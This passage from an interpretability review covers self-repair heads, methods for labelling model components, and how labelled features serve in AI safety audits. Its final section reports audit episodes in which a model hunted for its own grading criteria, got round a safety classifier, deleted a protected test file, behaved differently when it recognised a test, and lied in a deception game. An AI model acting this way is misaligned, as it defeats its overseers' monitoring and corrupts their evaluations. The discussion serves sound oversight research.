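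The backup heads contribute to self-repair in the opposite way:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "John" | Effect of attending to "John" | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to it more | lowers its logit | lowers it less |
| Backup | attends to it less | raises its logit | raises it more |

Removing the predicted name's direction from the name movers' output hardly affects most backup heads, so they must respond to something else in that output.

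In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the backup heads matter causally. Removing the name movers lowered the correct name's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

Ablating one head at a time is a poor way to find backup heads. Ranking heads by their ablation effect in the intact model scored 0.603 at identifying the eight backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed scored 0.941, but this method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

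Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also move names in more general text. The heads start moving names in IOI sentences too if they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Moving names seems to be part of what these heads ordinarily do, but earlier heads usually make it unnecessary in this task.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. They weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much each later component r contributed to the answer:

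contribution of r = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here λ is 1 for the intact signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for its opposite. A component with a negative slope γ_r, called a counterweight, contributes more as the signal weakens. On true-or-false questions in four models, 68 of 81 components had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed such a line, all seven with negative slopes.

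This is good evidence that self-repair can be gradual rather than switched on by damage. It is weaker evidence for prior opposition, because a negative slope is consistent with both rows of the table. A backup head that contributed nothing in the intact model would also have a negative slope.

Rushing and Nanda doubt that self-repair has a single explanation. They found that it varied greatly from token to token in ordinary text and sometimes overshot, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because ablating a head usually shrinks the final vector and normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of their effect to normalisation, but they swapped signals instead of deleting them, and swapping does not necessarily shrink the vector.

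Rushing and Nanda expect the damage to circuit studies to be limited, since the most important components usually still stand out. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

### A third label, and larger models

Ortu and colleagues later gave head 10.7 another label, calling it and 11.10 "factual recall heads", based on prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". Campregher, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025). GPT-2 Small gave the true answer on only 412 of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten raised this to 5,274, which looks like support for the label.

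Copy suppression predicts that the same change should reduce accuracy when the first sentence is true. On such prompts, the model's accuracy fell below 90% when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and below 70% when they multiplied it by ten. The heads had been suppressing a repeated word whether or not it was correct. The same treatment of random heads in those layers had little effect on the original prompts, which is some evidence against general damage from changes this large.

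The evidence from larger models is less complete. McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test on GPT-2 Medium, and the two heads that stood out were among its three most negative heads on IOI. They found weaker instances of copy suppression in Pythia models but don't claim to understand the mechanism there.

Campregher and colleagues found that strengthening the supposed factual heads in Pythia-6.9B also reduced correct answers. For some other heads, the sign of the effect depended on the kind of answer. L24H5 supports the false answer when the answer is a location and the true answer when it is a language. Its average effect over the whole dataset is close to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the kind of answer changed the size of the main heads' effects but not their sign.

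The other heads described so far in larger models are only partly explained. Gould and colleagues sorted examples of what their successor head does, but didn't test whether a description can reproduce its output. The same-set suppression rule covers only part of what the head it describes does with places.

### Copying before suppression

McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why suppressing heads might form. The heads could make the model less overconfident, correct crude copying by earlier heads, or cancel a side effect of GPT-2 using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The third reason can't be the whole explanation, because copy suppression also occurs in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

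*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, October 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Dahiya and Blondin tested three Pythia models on IOI at points throughout training. For a period early in training, each model preferred the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. In the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7% at step 2,000 of 143,000, then recovered to nearly 100%. The model's loss on ordinary text kept falling throughout the dip.

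At the low point, 21 heads were copying the repeated name. Replacing their outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. When Dahiya and Blondin changed the name that these heads read at the first mention, the heads supported the new name instead.

The researchers then identified the head whose removal did the most damage at the end of training, and traced it back. In all three models, this head lowers the repeated name's logit by the end, but had barely attended to that name at the low point. To test whether it could have prevented the dip, they copied its final weights into the early model:

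| Model | Attention to the second mention, low point → end | Gap to final performance closed by this head | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.9% → 93.4% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 6.2% → 33.6% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 1.4% → 52.7% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the 160M model's accuracy at only 36.3%. Training must therefore have changed what the head computes, not only how strong its output is.

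The order of events fits the idea that suppression develops to correct copying, but Dahiya and Blondin don't show that one causes the other. They also don't test whether the suppressing heads respond to the token the model predicts, which distinguishes copy suppression from simply attending to repeated names and lowering their scores. The copying heads also changed roles in the 160M model, where the group that did harm at step 2,000 later helped the right answer.

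## Describing a component over all its inputs

Researchers could test the account of head 10.7 on ordinary text because they already had a specific operation in mind. For most components they don't have one, so they first have to find out what the component does across everything the model reads. They can look at what it does on samples of text, read its weights, compare its behaviour with its own average, or split it into simpler units, though each method misses different things.

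### Sampling text

The quickest way to label a component is to collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can go badly wrong, because each corpus can support a different confident label for the same component. BERT is a 2018 Google model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event. In the top sentences from novels, somebody took an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

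Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both found one in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. However, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across four corpora, and random directions in the vector space produced a pattern just as often as neurons (82%). Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that each corpus occupies its own region of the space, where neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to share a theme, even if the model doesn't use that direction.

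They also looked beyond the top ten sentences and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, this happened for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs. It happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages for 7.4% of pairs, and in the same direction for 5.9%, about twice as many as if the trends in the two corpora were unrelated. Some neurons therefore keep a meaning from one corpus to another, but the top sentences don't show which neurons these are.

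Sparse autoencoder features are more likely to be real units than the coordinates of BERT's sentence vector, but any component's top examples can be misleading. In a recent case, the answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5, which helps choose answers to multiple-choice questions, had no such questions among its top examples.

A random sample avoids this bias towards extreme cases, but it can easily miss a rare role. Suppose a head plays some role in 1 of 10,000 contexts. The chance that 10,000 random contexts include no example of it is

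(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

For a 95% chance of at least one example, the sample has to be about three times as large:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000

One example is rarely enough to recognise a role, and a 95% chance of seeing at least ten examples requires about 157,000 contexts. Computers can easily process that much text, but a person who spent 20 seconds on each of even 30,000 contexts would need 167 hours for a single head.

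By the same arithmetic, if n random contexts contain no example of a role, researchers could report with 95% confidence that the role occurs in fewer than about 3/n of contexts. This assumes that whoever read the contexts would have recognised an example, which is doubtful for a head like the one that avoids members of the same set.

Researchers can also sample by effect, as McDougall and colleagues did for head 10.7 when they drew examples from the 5% of completions where the head had the largest effect. This finds rare roles if they are strong. All three kinds of sampling are likely to miss a role that is both rare and weak.

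### Which inputs to sample

How often a role occurs depends on where the contexts come from. Training text is the natural choice for explaining why a component formed, because that text shaped its weights. Deployment text is better for predicting what the model will do in use. The two kinds of text can differ greatly. Luger and colleagues note that multiple-choice questions are a small percentage of their full dataset, but every request to a quiz app might contain one.

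The 3/n bound doesn't apply to adversarial input, because such input isn't a random sample. Someone who searches for a prompt that triggers a particular behaviour may find the one context in 10,000 that does.

Changing the inputs can also make one mechanism look like several. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared copying circuits in Pythia models across inputs from different frequency bands. The circuits shared a core that included every head labelled as an induction head in the 1-billion-parameter model and seven of eight in the 410-million-parameter model. Getting different lists of components from two samples of text is, on its own, weak evidence that the components' roles differ between the samples.

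### Reading roles from the weights

A head's weights are the same however seldom an input occurs, so they can reveal roles that a sample would miss. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a method called MAPS that works from the OV circuit without running the model. It multiplies the embedding matrix, the head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix:

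M = E · W_OV · U

M has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in the row for "France" and the column for "Paris" estimates how much the head would raise the score of "Paris" if it attended to "France". To score a head on a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva took a list of known pairs and checked each first token's row:

relation score = pairs whose second token is among the row's top k / all pairs

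For most relations, k was 10, or 25 in Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. Taking the lowest entries instead of the highest gives a score for suppression. Elhelo and Geva counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. They chose this threshold after comparing several with the scores of randomly initialised heads.

They scored the heads of six models on 20 relations in four categories: algorithmic (such as copying a word or giving its first letter), knowledge (capitals), linguistic (antonyms and past tenses) and translation. Of the heads that implemented any relation, some had relations from more than one category:

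| Model | Heads with relations in several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20% |
| Pythia-12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that smaller models tend to encode more relations in a single head. They treat Llama-3.1-8B as an exception, perhaps because groups of its heads share some weights. But the two Pythia models have the same share of multi-relation heads, as do the two Llama models, so the differences could equally come from the model family.

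The percentages are also hard to interpret as the share of heads that are polysemantic. With a threshold of 15%, a head can qualify for two relations while failing on 85% of the pairs for each, so the percentages may be too high. They may also miss some polysemantic heads, because a head may have roles outside the 20 relations.

Two experiments support the scores. In the first, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked which tokens each head promoted. For most relations in Llama-3.1-8B, the results correlated strongly with the scores from the weights. When the heads could attend to the rest of the prompt, the correlation was 0.85 for capitals but fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for giving a word's last letter, which suggests that some heads do something else in context.

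In the second experiment, they ablated the highest-scoring heads for a relation, up to 150 at a time in most models. These are some of the results for Pythia-12B, with control tasks that use other relations:

| Relation | Accuracy, intact | Relation's heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Control tasks, intact → relation's heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
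| Copying names | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% → 92% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

The heads clearly matter for the relations that MAPS assigned to them. The last column is less informative about reuse, because Elhelo and Geva chose control tasks that shared less than 15% of the target relation's heads. Even so, ablating the heads for comparatives lowered performance on the control tasks by 29 percentage points, so "comparative head" would be too narrow a name for at least some of them.

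Researchers can also use MAPS to look for roles they haven't specified in advance. For each head in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, Elhelo and Geva found the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV matrix enlarges most, took the five highest entries in each token's row, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads. One head, for example, maps a unit of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". People who checked a sample agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern.

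The main limitation is that M covers only the OV half of a head. It estimates what the head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether the head ever attends there. This method would probably classify the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as an ordinary copying head, because everything unusual about it is in the QK circuit. In GPT-2 Small, MAPS found all the name movers and negative name movers, along with 25 other heads that perform similar operations. Those heads could copy or suppress names, but some may seldom attend to a name.

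M is also limited to operations that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes idioms and anything that depends on position. The method finds fewer roles in early layers, whose output may not correspond to words.

### Separating usual from context-specific behaviour

A head's typical behaviour on ordinary text is a useful baseline, because it lets researchers pick out what the head does differently in a particular text. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, built one from averages over about 2 million tokens of text. For each pair of tokens s and t, they recorded W_st, the average attention that the head pays from s to t when both are present. They also recorded μ_t, the average vector that the head would write after reading t. Leaving aside repeated tokens, the prediction for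 a new text is:

expected attention from s to t = W_st / (sum of W_su over all tokens u in the text)

expected output at s = sum over t of (expected attention to t) · μ_t

Suppose a head's average attention from "was" is 0.30 to "October" and 0.10 to "cold". In a text where it can attend only to these two words, the expected attention is 0.75 and 0.25. The prediction depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. Adler and colleagues then measured how far the head's real output departs from it:

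deviation = 1 − cosine(actual output, expected output)

The difference between the two outputs has two parts. One comes from unusual attention, when the head attends to different tokens than it typically would. The other comes from unusual content, when a token's vector carries information from this particular text. The next table gives averages over all heads in GPT-2 Small. The last column is the increase in loss when the expected output replaces the real output of every head:

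| Prompt | Deviation | From attention | From content | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens with a repeated part | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 9.19 |
| Few-shot task | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 9.90 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 2.36 |
| Random tokens without repetition | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.82 |

The model depends most on context-specific behaviour in the first two rows, where the answer can only come from the prompt. But the deviation is as high for meaningless random tokens as for web text, because averages from real text don't predict attention between tokens that rarely occur together. A high deviation therefore shows that a head is behaving unusually, in a way that may not be useful.

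Adler and colleagues ranked the 144 heads by averaging each head's outputs over many contexts before comparing them with the prediction. The top 20 included three induction heads and five name movers or backup name movers. Five others move information about absolute position. Another, head 9.8, seems to move the document's topic, since its eight largest deviations all decoded to words for the topic. The researchers found no role they were confident in for two of the top 20, and they had only an uncertain label from an earlier survey for a third.

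Duplicate token heads and previous token heads ranked near the bottom. A duplicate token head attends to copies of the current token, and its averages predict this behavior almost perfectly. A previous token head is hard to predict in any one text, but the errors cancel when its outputs are averaged over many texts. Both kinds supply information that induction heads and the IOI circuit need, so a head can rank low and still be important.

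A high rank doesn't guarantee importance for a given task either. In Gemma-2-2B, Adler and colleagues built function vectors from ten heads at a time, chosen by deviation or by the usual patching test. They added each vector to prompts without examples. For past tenses, the model then answered correctly 96% of the time with the heads chosen by deviation and 47% with those chosen by patching. For capitals, the figures were 1% and 91%.

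The averages could also easily miss a role that concerns rare words, because they cover the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up about two-thirds of the text, and pool the rest. The results changed little with other corpora, but the researchers note that the analysis always describes a head relative to the chosen corpus.

### Dividing an attention layer differently

The methods so far describe whole attention heads. Luger and colleagues discuss three methods that replace the heads of a layer with a larger number of simpler units. Attention-output SAEs, which Kissane and colleagues used for their census of GPT-2 Small, decompose the heads' output. Multi-token transcoders keep the model's own attention patterns and learn new units that mix them. Low-rank sparse attention also learns new QK circuits, each shared by a group of units.

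In all three, each unit writes along one fixed direction, so its OV circuit has rank one. This helps with polysemantic heads, because unrelated operations usually write in different directions and so end up in different units. It also helps when several heads jointly write one feature, since their outputs add up to a single direction.

Luger and colleagues object that the design breaks up operations that are each better understood as a whole. Succession and copying both split into many units, as induction did in the census. The design also doesn't simplify the QK side, because each unit's rule for where to attend can still use many directions at once.

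If a better decomposition existed, they would expect it to split the line-width head into three units and keep the answer selection head as a single unit with many output directions. They don't know how many directions a typical unit would need. Two to six would be manageable, since researchers have interpreted objects of that size before. A unit that needed nearly as many as a whole head would be hard to describe even if it performed only one operation. They suggest trying the existing methods on a few early-layer heads that people already understand, to see whether the units match known behaviours.

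*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits up the model's weights, so it doesn't have to fix component boundaries in advance. It finds that the resulting parts span several attention heads, based mostly on their having non-zero weights in each head. The paper calls this weak evidence of distributed computation, since a non-zero weight can have little effect.

### When the group is precise and the heads are not

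In a real language model, it is hard to tell why an attention head looks uninterpretable. The head might be polysemantic, belong to a computation spread over several heads, or only look confusing because the researcher divided the layer badly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study from ICML 2026, addresses this problem using small transformers whose correct computation is known.

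The training sequences come from a process with several independent hidden factors. To predict the next symbol, the model has to keep a separate estimate for each factor, and theory specifies how each new symbol should change that estimate. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicted that a model would store the factors in orthogonal subspaces, meaning that the directions used for one factor are at right angles to those used for another. It tested this by measuring the overlap between the subspaces and checking whether their dimensions add up. The attention heads might divide in the same way, with one head or group of heads for each factor.

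They don't have to. The theory fixes only the total that all the heads together write into a factor's subspace:

required effect of token j on a factor = sum over heads of (attention to j) · (what the head's OV circuit writes for that factor)

Many combinations of heads give the same total. Suppose a factor needs an effect of 0.50 from the latest token and 0.25 from the one before (the numbers are invented):

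| | Latest token | Token before |
|---|---|---|
| Solution 1, head A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Solution 1, head B | 0 | 0 |
| Solution 2, head A | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Solution 2, head B | −0.20 | −0.15 |

Both solutions are exactly right, but in the second, a researcher who studied only head B would conclude that it opposes the factor, and one who studied only head A would find that it overshoots. Either head could also contribute to other factors.

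In the trained models, some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together to implement a single factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training. The study recovers the computation with a measure called effective subspace attention, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what they write into one factor's subspace. This measure can match the theory even when each head's attention pattern makes no sense on its own.

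This result shows that precise computation doesn't require interpretable heads, but it doesn't show how often real models work this way. Using the measure also requires knowing which subspace to look at. The theory identifies that subspace for these models, but in a language model researchers would first have to find the factors.

### Several labels per component, and people to check them

The simplest way to describe a component with several roles is to give it several labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this automatically for neurons and SAE features. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, groups them by meaning into five clusters, and asks a language model to describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are similar, the component probably responds to one thing. An earlier study labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as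 possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the articles "a" and "an".

To test a description, the researchers generated new texts that fit it and compared the component's activation on these with its activation on control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the component more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance:

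| Components | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Method with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column makes PRISM look much better than it is, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The best of the real descriptions scored 0.85, so they clearly contain information. But the average PRISM description is about as good as a single label for GPT-2 XL neurons and somewhat worse for the other components. For GPT-2 XL, five descriptions of similar quality are still an improvement, because they cover more of what activates the neuron.

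PRISM describes what activates a component but not what the activation does. It also draws only on strong activations in one corpus, so it can miss the same roles that other methods using top examples miss. The paper acknowledges that it may miss rare patterns.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can check automatic labels. Their tool covers all 16,384 features of one sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B. Three language models each described every feature, and automatic tests scored how well the descriptions distinguished text that activates the feature from other text. Three experts then compared descriptions with examples and sorted features into five categories, such as "well explained" and "noisy" (the examples have no common pattern). Each expert sorted 85 to 106 features by hand in about two hours, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest.

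By this procedure, 45–51% of features were well explained and 43–46% were noisy. Both figures depend almost entirely on the classifier. One author, with help from a language model, labelled 233 of the features separately as a reference. The experts' hand-assigned labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 against this reference, where 1 is perfect agreement across the five categories, while the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set is largely features that the tool had selected as difficult, so the classifier may do better on features outside it.

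The experiment gives stronger evidence against relying on automatic scores. A rule that used only automatic measurements scored 0.36, while the three experts together scored 0.62. The rule also classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. The experts noticed problems that no check of a single feature would reveal. For example, one feature activated on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each description looked accurate on its own, and an expert found the problem by comparing the two features.

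The "noisy" category probably includes some polysemantic features, and Kim and colleagues say that these may need a category of their own. Twenty examples per feature, spread over weak and strong activations, are also too few to reliably find a minor role. If a role accounts for 5% of those examples on average, a set of 20 will contain no examples of it about 36% of the time.

### A record for one component

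No single method covers everything a component does, so a useful description has to include what the researchers examined and how much they explained. For head 10.7, the published results are enough to fill in such a record:

| Entry | Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| Distribution | OpenWebText, with examples for inspection drawn from the 5% of completions where the head has most effect |
| Roles | Lowers the score of a token that the model is predicting and that already occurs in the text |
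| Share of effect | 76.9% of the head's direct effect on predictions, by KL divergence |
| Unexplained | 23.1%, some of which is probably suppression of related words; effects through later components; much of what determines how strongly the head attends |
| Tests passed | Ablation on web text; checks of the QK and OV circuits across the whole vocabulary; a run that kept only the described operation |

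If a component has several roles, the record should give a share and a sign for each. These shares may not sum to the share for the whole description, because effects can cancel and KL divergence isn't additive, so the record should also include a test that keeps all the roles at once. For roles that nobody observed, it can give the size of the random sample and the 3/n bound. If the operation spans several heads, the record should describe the group.

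The last entry has to name each test because a head can pass some and fail others, as several heads that Quirke examined did. The word "validated" alone would not show which tests a head passed.

Most heads with well-known names would have gaps in this record. The successor head in Pythia-1.4B comes closer than most to a complete one, since Gould and colleagues measured how much of its benefit on ordinary text comes from each role. But they didn't run the model with the head limited to those roles, so its entry for tests would be incomplete.

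## Single-role labels in safety audits

AI developers already use labelled components to check whether their models are safe, though few components have been studied in as much detail as head 10.7. In a safety audit, researchers look for signs that a model deceives people, cheats on its tasks or behaves better when its input looks like a test. Most of the evidence comes from what the model writes and does. Anthropic also examines which labelled features are active at the time, such as "strategic manipulation" and "fake or suspicious content".

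The case against relying on such labels has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Auditors choose features by their labels and treat activity as a sign of whatever the label names.
2. The labels rest on narrow evidence, usually the texts that activate the feature most.
3. Features have roles that their labels leave out.
4. An audit can therefore miss the behaviour it is looking for, raise false alarms, or cause side effects when auditors alter a feature.

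The premise about other roles has the least support, because the best evidence of components with several roles comes from attention heads. Sparse autoencoders are designed to separate roles, though they don't always succeed, so auditors can reasonably expect fewer hidden roles in a feature than in a head. But the conclusion depends only partly on hidden roles. A feature that represents only the idea of deception will still be active when the model processes a spy novel, and an auditor who interprets that activity as lying will be wrong.

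### From an active feature to a behaviour

Neuroscientists have long had the same difficulty with brain scans. For example, if one experiment shows that a brain region is active when people read words, researchers who see it active in another experiment might conclude that those participants were processing words too. Russell Poldrack analysed this step, called reverse inference, in 2006. It isn't logically valid, and its strength depends on how selectively the region responds. If many other tasks also activate the region, its activity is weak evidence for any one of them.

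In an audit, the reverse inference goes from "the deception feature is active" to "the model is deceiving someone". Bayes' rule gives its strength:

P(deceptive | active) = P(active | deceptive) · P(deceptive) / P(active)

Suppose that 1% of a model's transcripts are deceptive, and that the feature is active in 60% of those and in 5% of the rest (the numbers are invented). For 100,000 transcripts, this gives:

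| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,550 | 94,450 | 100,000 |

When the feature is active, the chance of deception is about 11% (600 / 5,550). That is much higher than the 1% base rate, so the feature is useful for deciding which transcripts to read first, but about eight in nine flagged transcripts are honest. The chance falls only to about 0.4% (400 / 94,450) when the feature is inactive, and an auditor who reads only the flagged transcripts will miss 400 of the 1,000 deceptive ones.

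Making the feature more sensitive would not help much with the false alarms. Even if it were active in every deceptive transcript, only 17% of flagged transcripts would be deceptive. To reach 50% at the original sensitivity, the feature would have to be active in about 0.6% of honest transcripts instead of 5%. Adding a second feature with the same error rates and flagging only transcripts where both were active would raise the figure to 59%, but only if the two features made their mistakes independently. Two features that both respond to talk of lying will tend to be active on the same honest transcripts.

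Auditors therefore need to know how often a feature is active when the behaviour occurs and how often it is active when the behaviour doesn't. Labels seldom come with either number. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported early examples of deception-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. To check a feature's description, they had another model rate, from 0 to 3, how well it fits each of a set of texts that activate the feature. A high score means that the concept is usually present when the feature is active, but it doesn't show how often the concept is present when the feature is inactive. The concept also differs from the behaviour, and Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is not the same as lying.

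### Labelled features in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic publishes a safety report, called a system card, for each major model. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first of these to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. The researchers wanted to know whether the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and looked for features that became more active during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A language model wrote most of the labels, and people labelled a few features of special interest.

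The labels clearly guided which features the researchers studied further. On one set of test scenarios, the ten features with the largest increases included "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text", but also "word fragments and partial tokens" and "colons after JSON field names in schemas". The later experiments included only features with labels like the first two. This was a sensible use of limited time, but it assumes that a feature with a dull label has no interesting role.

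The researchers then inhibited ten chosen features and four directions derived from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". To inhibit a direction, they pushed the model's activations the opposite way at every token. The unaltered model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios that tempt it to, and it said in over 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test. Inhibiting any of the features or directions made it say this less often. Inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, compared with about 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.

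As a control, they inhibited ten random features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved. This counts against the idea that any strong disturbance would have the same effect. But if a quarter of all features could cause misbehaviour, a random ten would include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so the control only rules out misbehaviour as a fairly common side effect of inhibiting features. The result also varied by type of test, and inhibiting the features being studied caused no misbehaviour in scenarios about financial crime.

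Anthropic acknowledges that the chosen features and directions might combine awareness of tests with something else that restrains the model, such as a sense of right and wrong. It considers this unlikely, partly because the texts and words associated with the features don't suggest ethics. The feature labels are based on the same kind of evidence, so this argument can't show that they are complete. The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" also promotes the word "fraud". A feature that helps the model recognise fraud could discourage misconduct whether or not the model suspects a test.

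The features were weak predictors of natural behaviour too. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, four of the features distinguished misaligned responses from aligned ones only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that these features explain a small part of the variation in behaviour.

By February 2026, labelled features had become one of several interpretability tools in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The others were attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence a particular output, and language models trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April and describes monitoring on a much larger scale:

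1. Researchers listed concepts of concern, including deception, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and distress.
2. An automated system wrote pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and used them to find matching features.
3. The researchers sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% by the standard of a calibration set.
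4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline dropped groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
5. People read the most concerning groups that remained.

Most of these features had to respond to a difference between texts, which weakens the premise that auditors choose features by label. The procedure also addresses false alarms. With a top 1% threshold, each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 100 such features were active independently, they would together flag about 63% of ordinary transcripts, so some filter is essential, though it can't recover a transcript that no feature flagged.

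Several of the flagged episodes were worth finding. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its own grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. Anthropic worries that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as morally binding. The claim that the model represents them this way depends heavily on the label, because the feature might respond to any awkward departure from instructions.

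In a third episode, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. Features related to policy violations and secrecy were active while the model planned a way around the block. But verbal descriptions of its activations suggested that it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features were evidence that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought doing so was wrong. Without the verbal descriptions, an auditor could easily have concluded that the model knew it was misbehaving.

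Anthropic also draws conclusions from the absence of active features. The model once wrote a search query that was too broad and exposed the answer to its own task. No concerning features were active, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the exposure was an accident. It may well have been, but the strength of this evidence depends on how often the features miss something, and the same system card describes a likely miss. When the model deleted a test file that it was not supposed to modify, descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the researchers found no feature for awareness of a grader. They suspect that their sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned one, in which case the miss was not caused by a feature having extra roles.

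These details may not match current practice. More recent cards include Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.

### Deception features during actual lies

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested whether features labelled "deception" are active when a model lies. In an adapted party game with two teams, the model receives an invented record of the first rounds, learns that it is secretly the villains' leader, and has to answer when the other players demand to know its team. A truthful answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, but the researchers ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, too few to compare how often the models lie.

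For some of the lies told in the game, researchers checked features from a public dictionary for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Only one, "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. It may not be a good lie detector either, because the game gives the model a secret to keep whether or not it lies. Testing this would require measuring the feature's activity on honest answers in the same game.

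They also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction as the model runs. They tested more than 100 features with deception-related labels. With these turned down as far as the software allowed, the model still claimed "I am a Snail" when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the software could at least control a topic.

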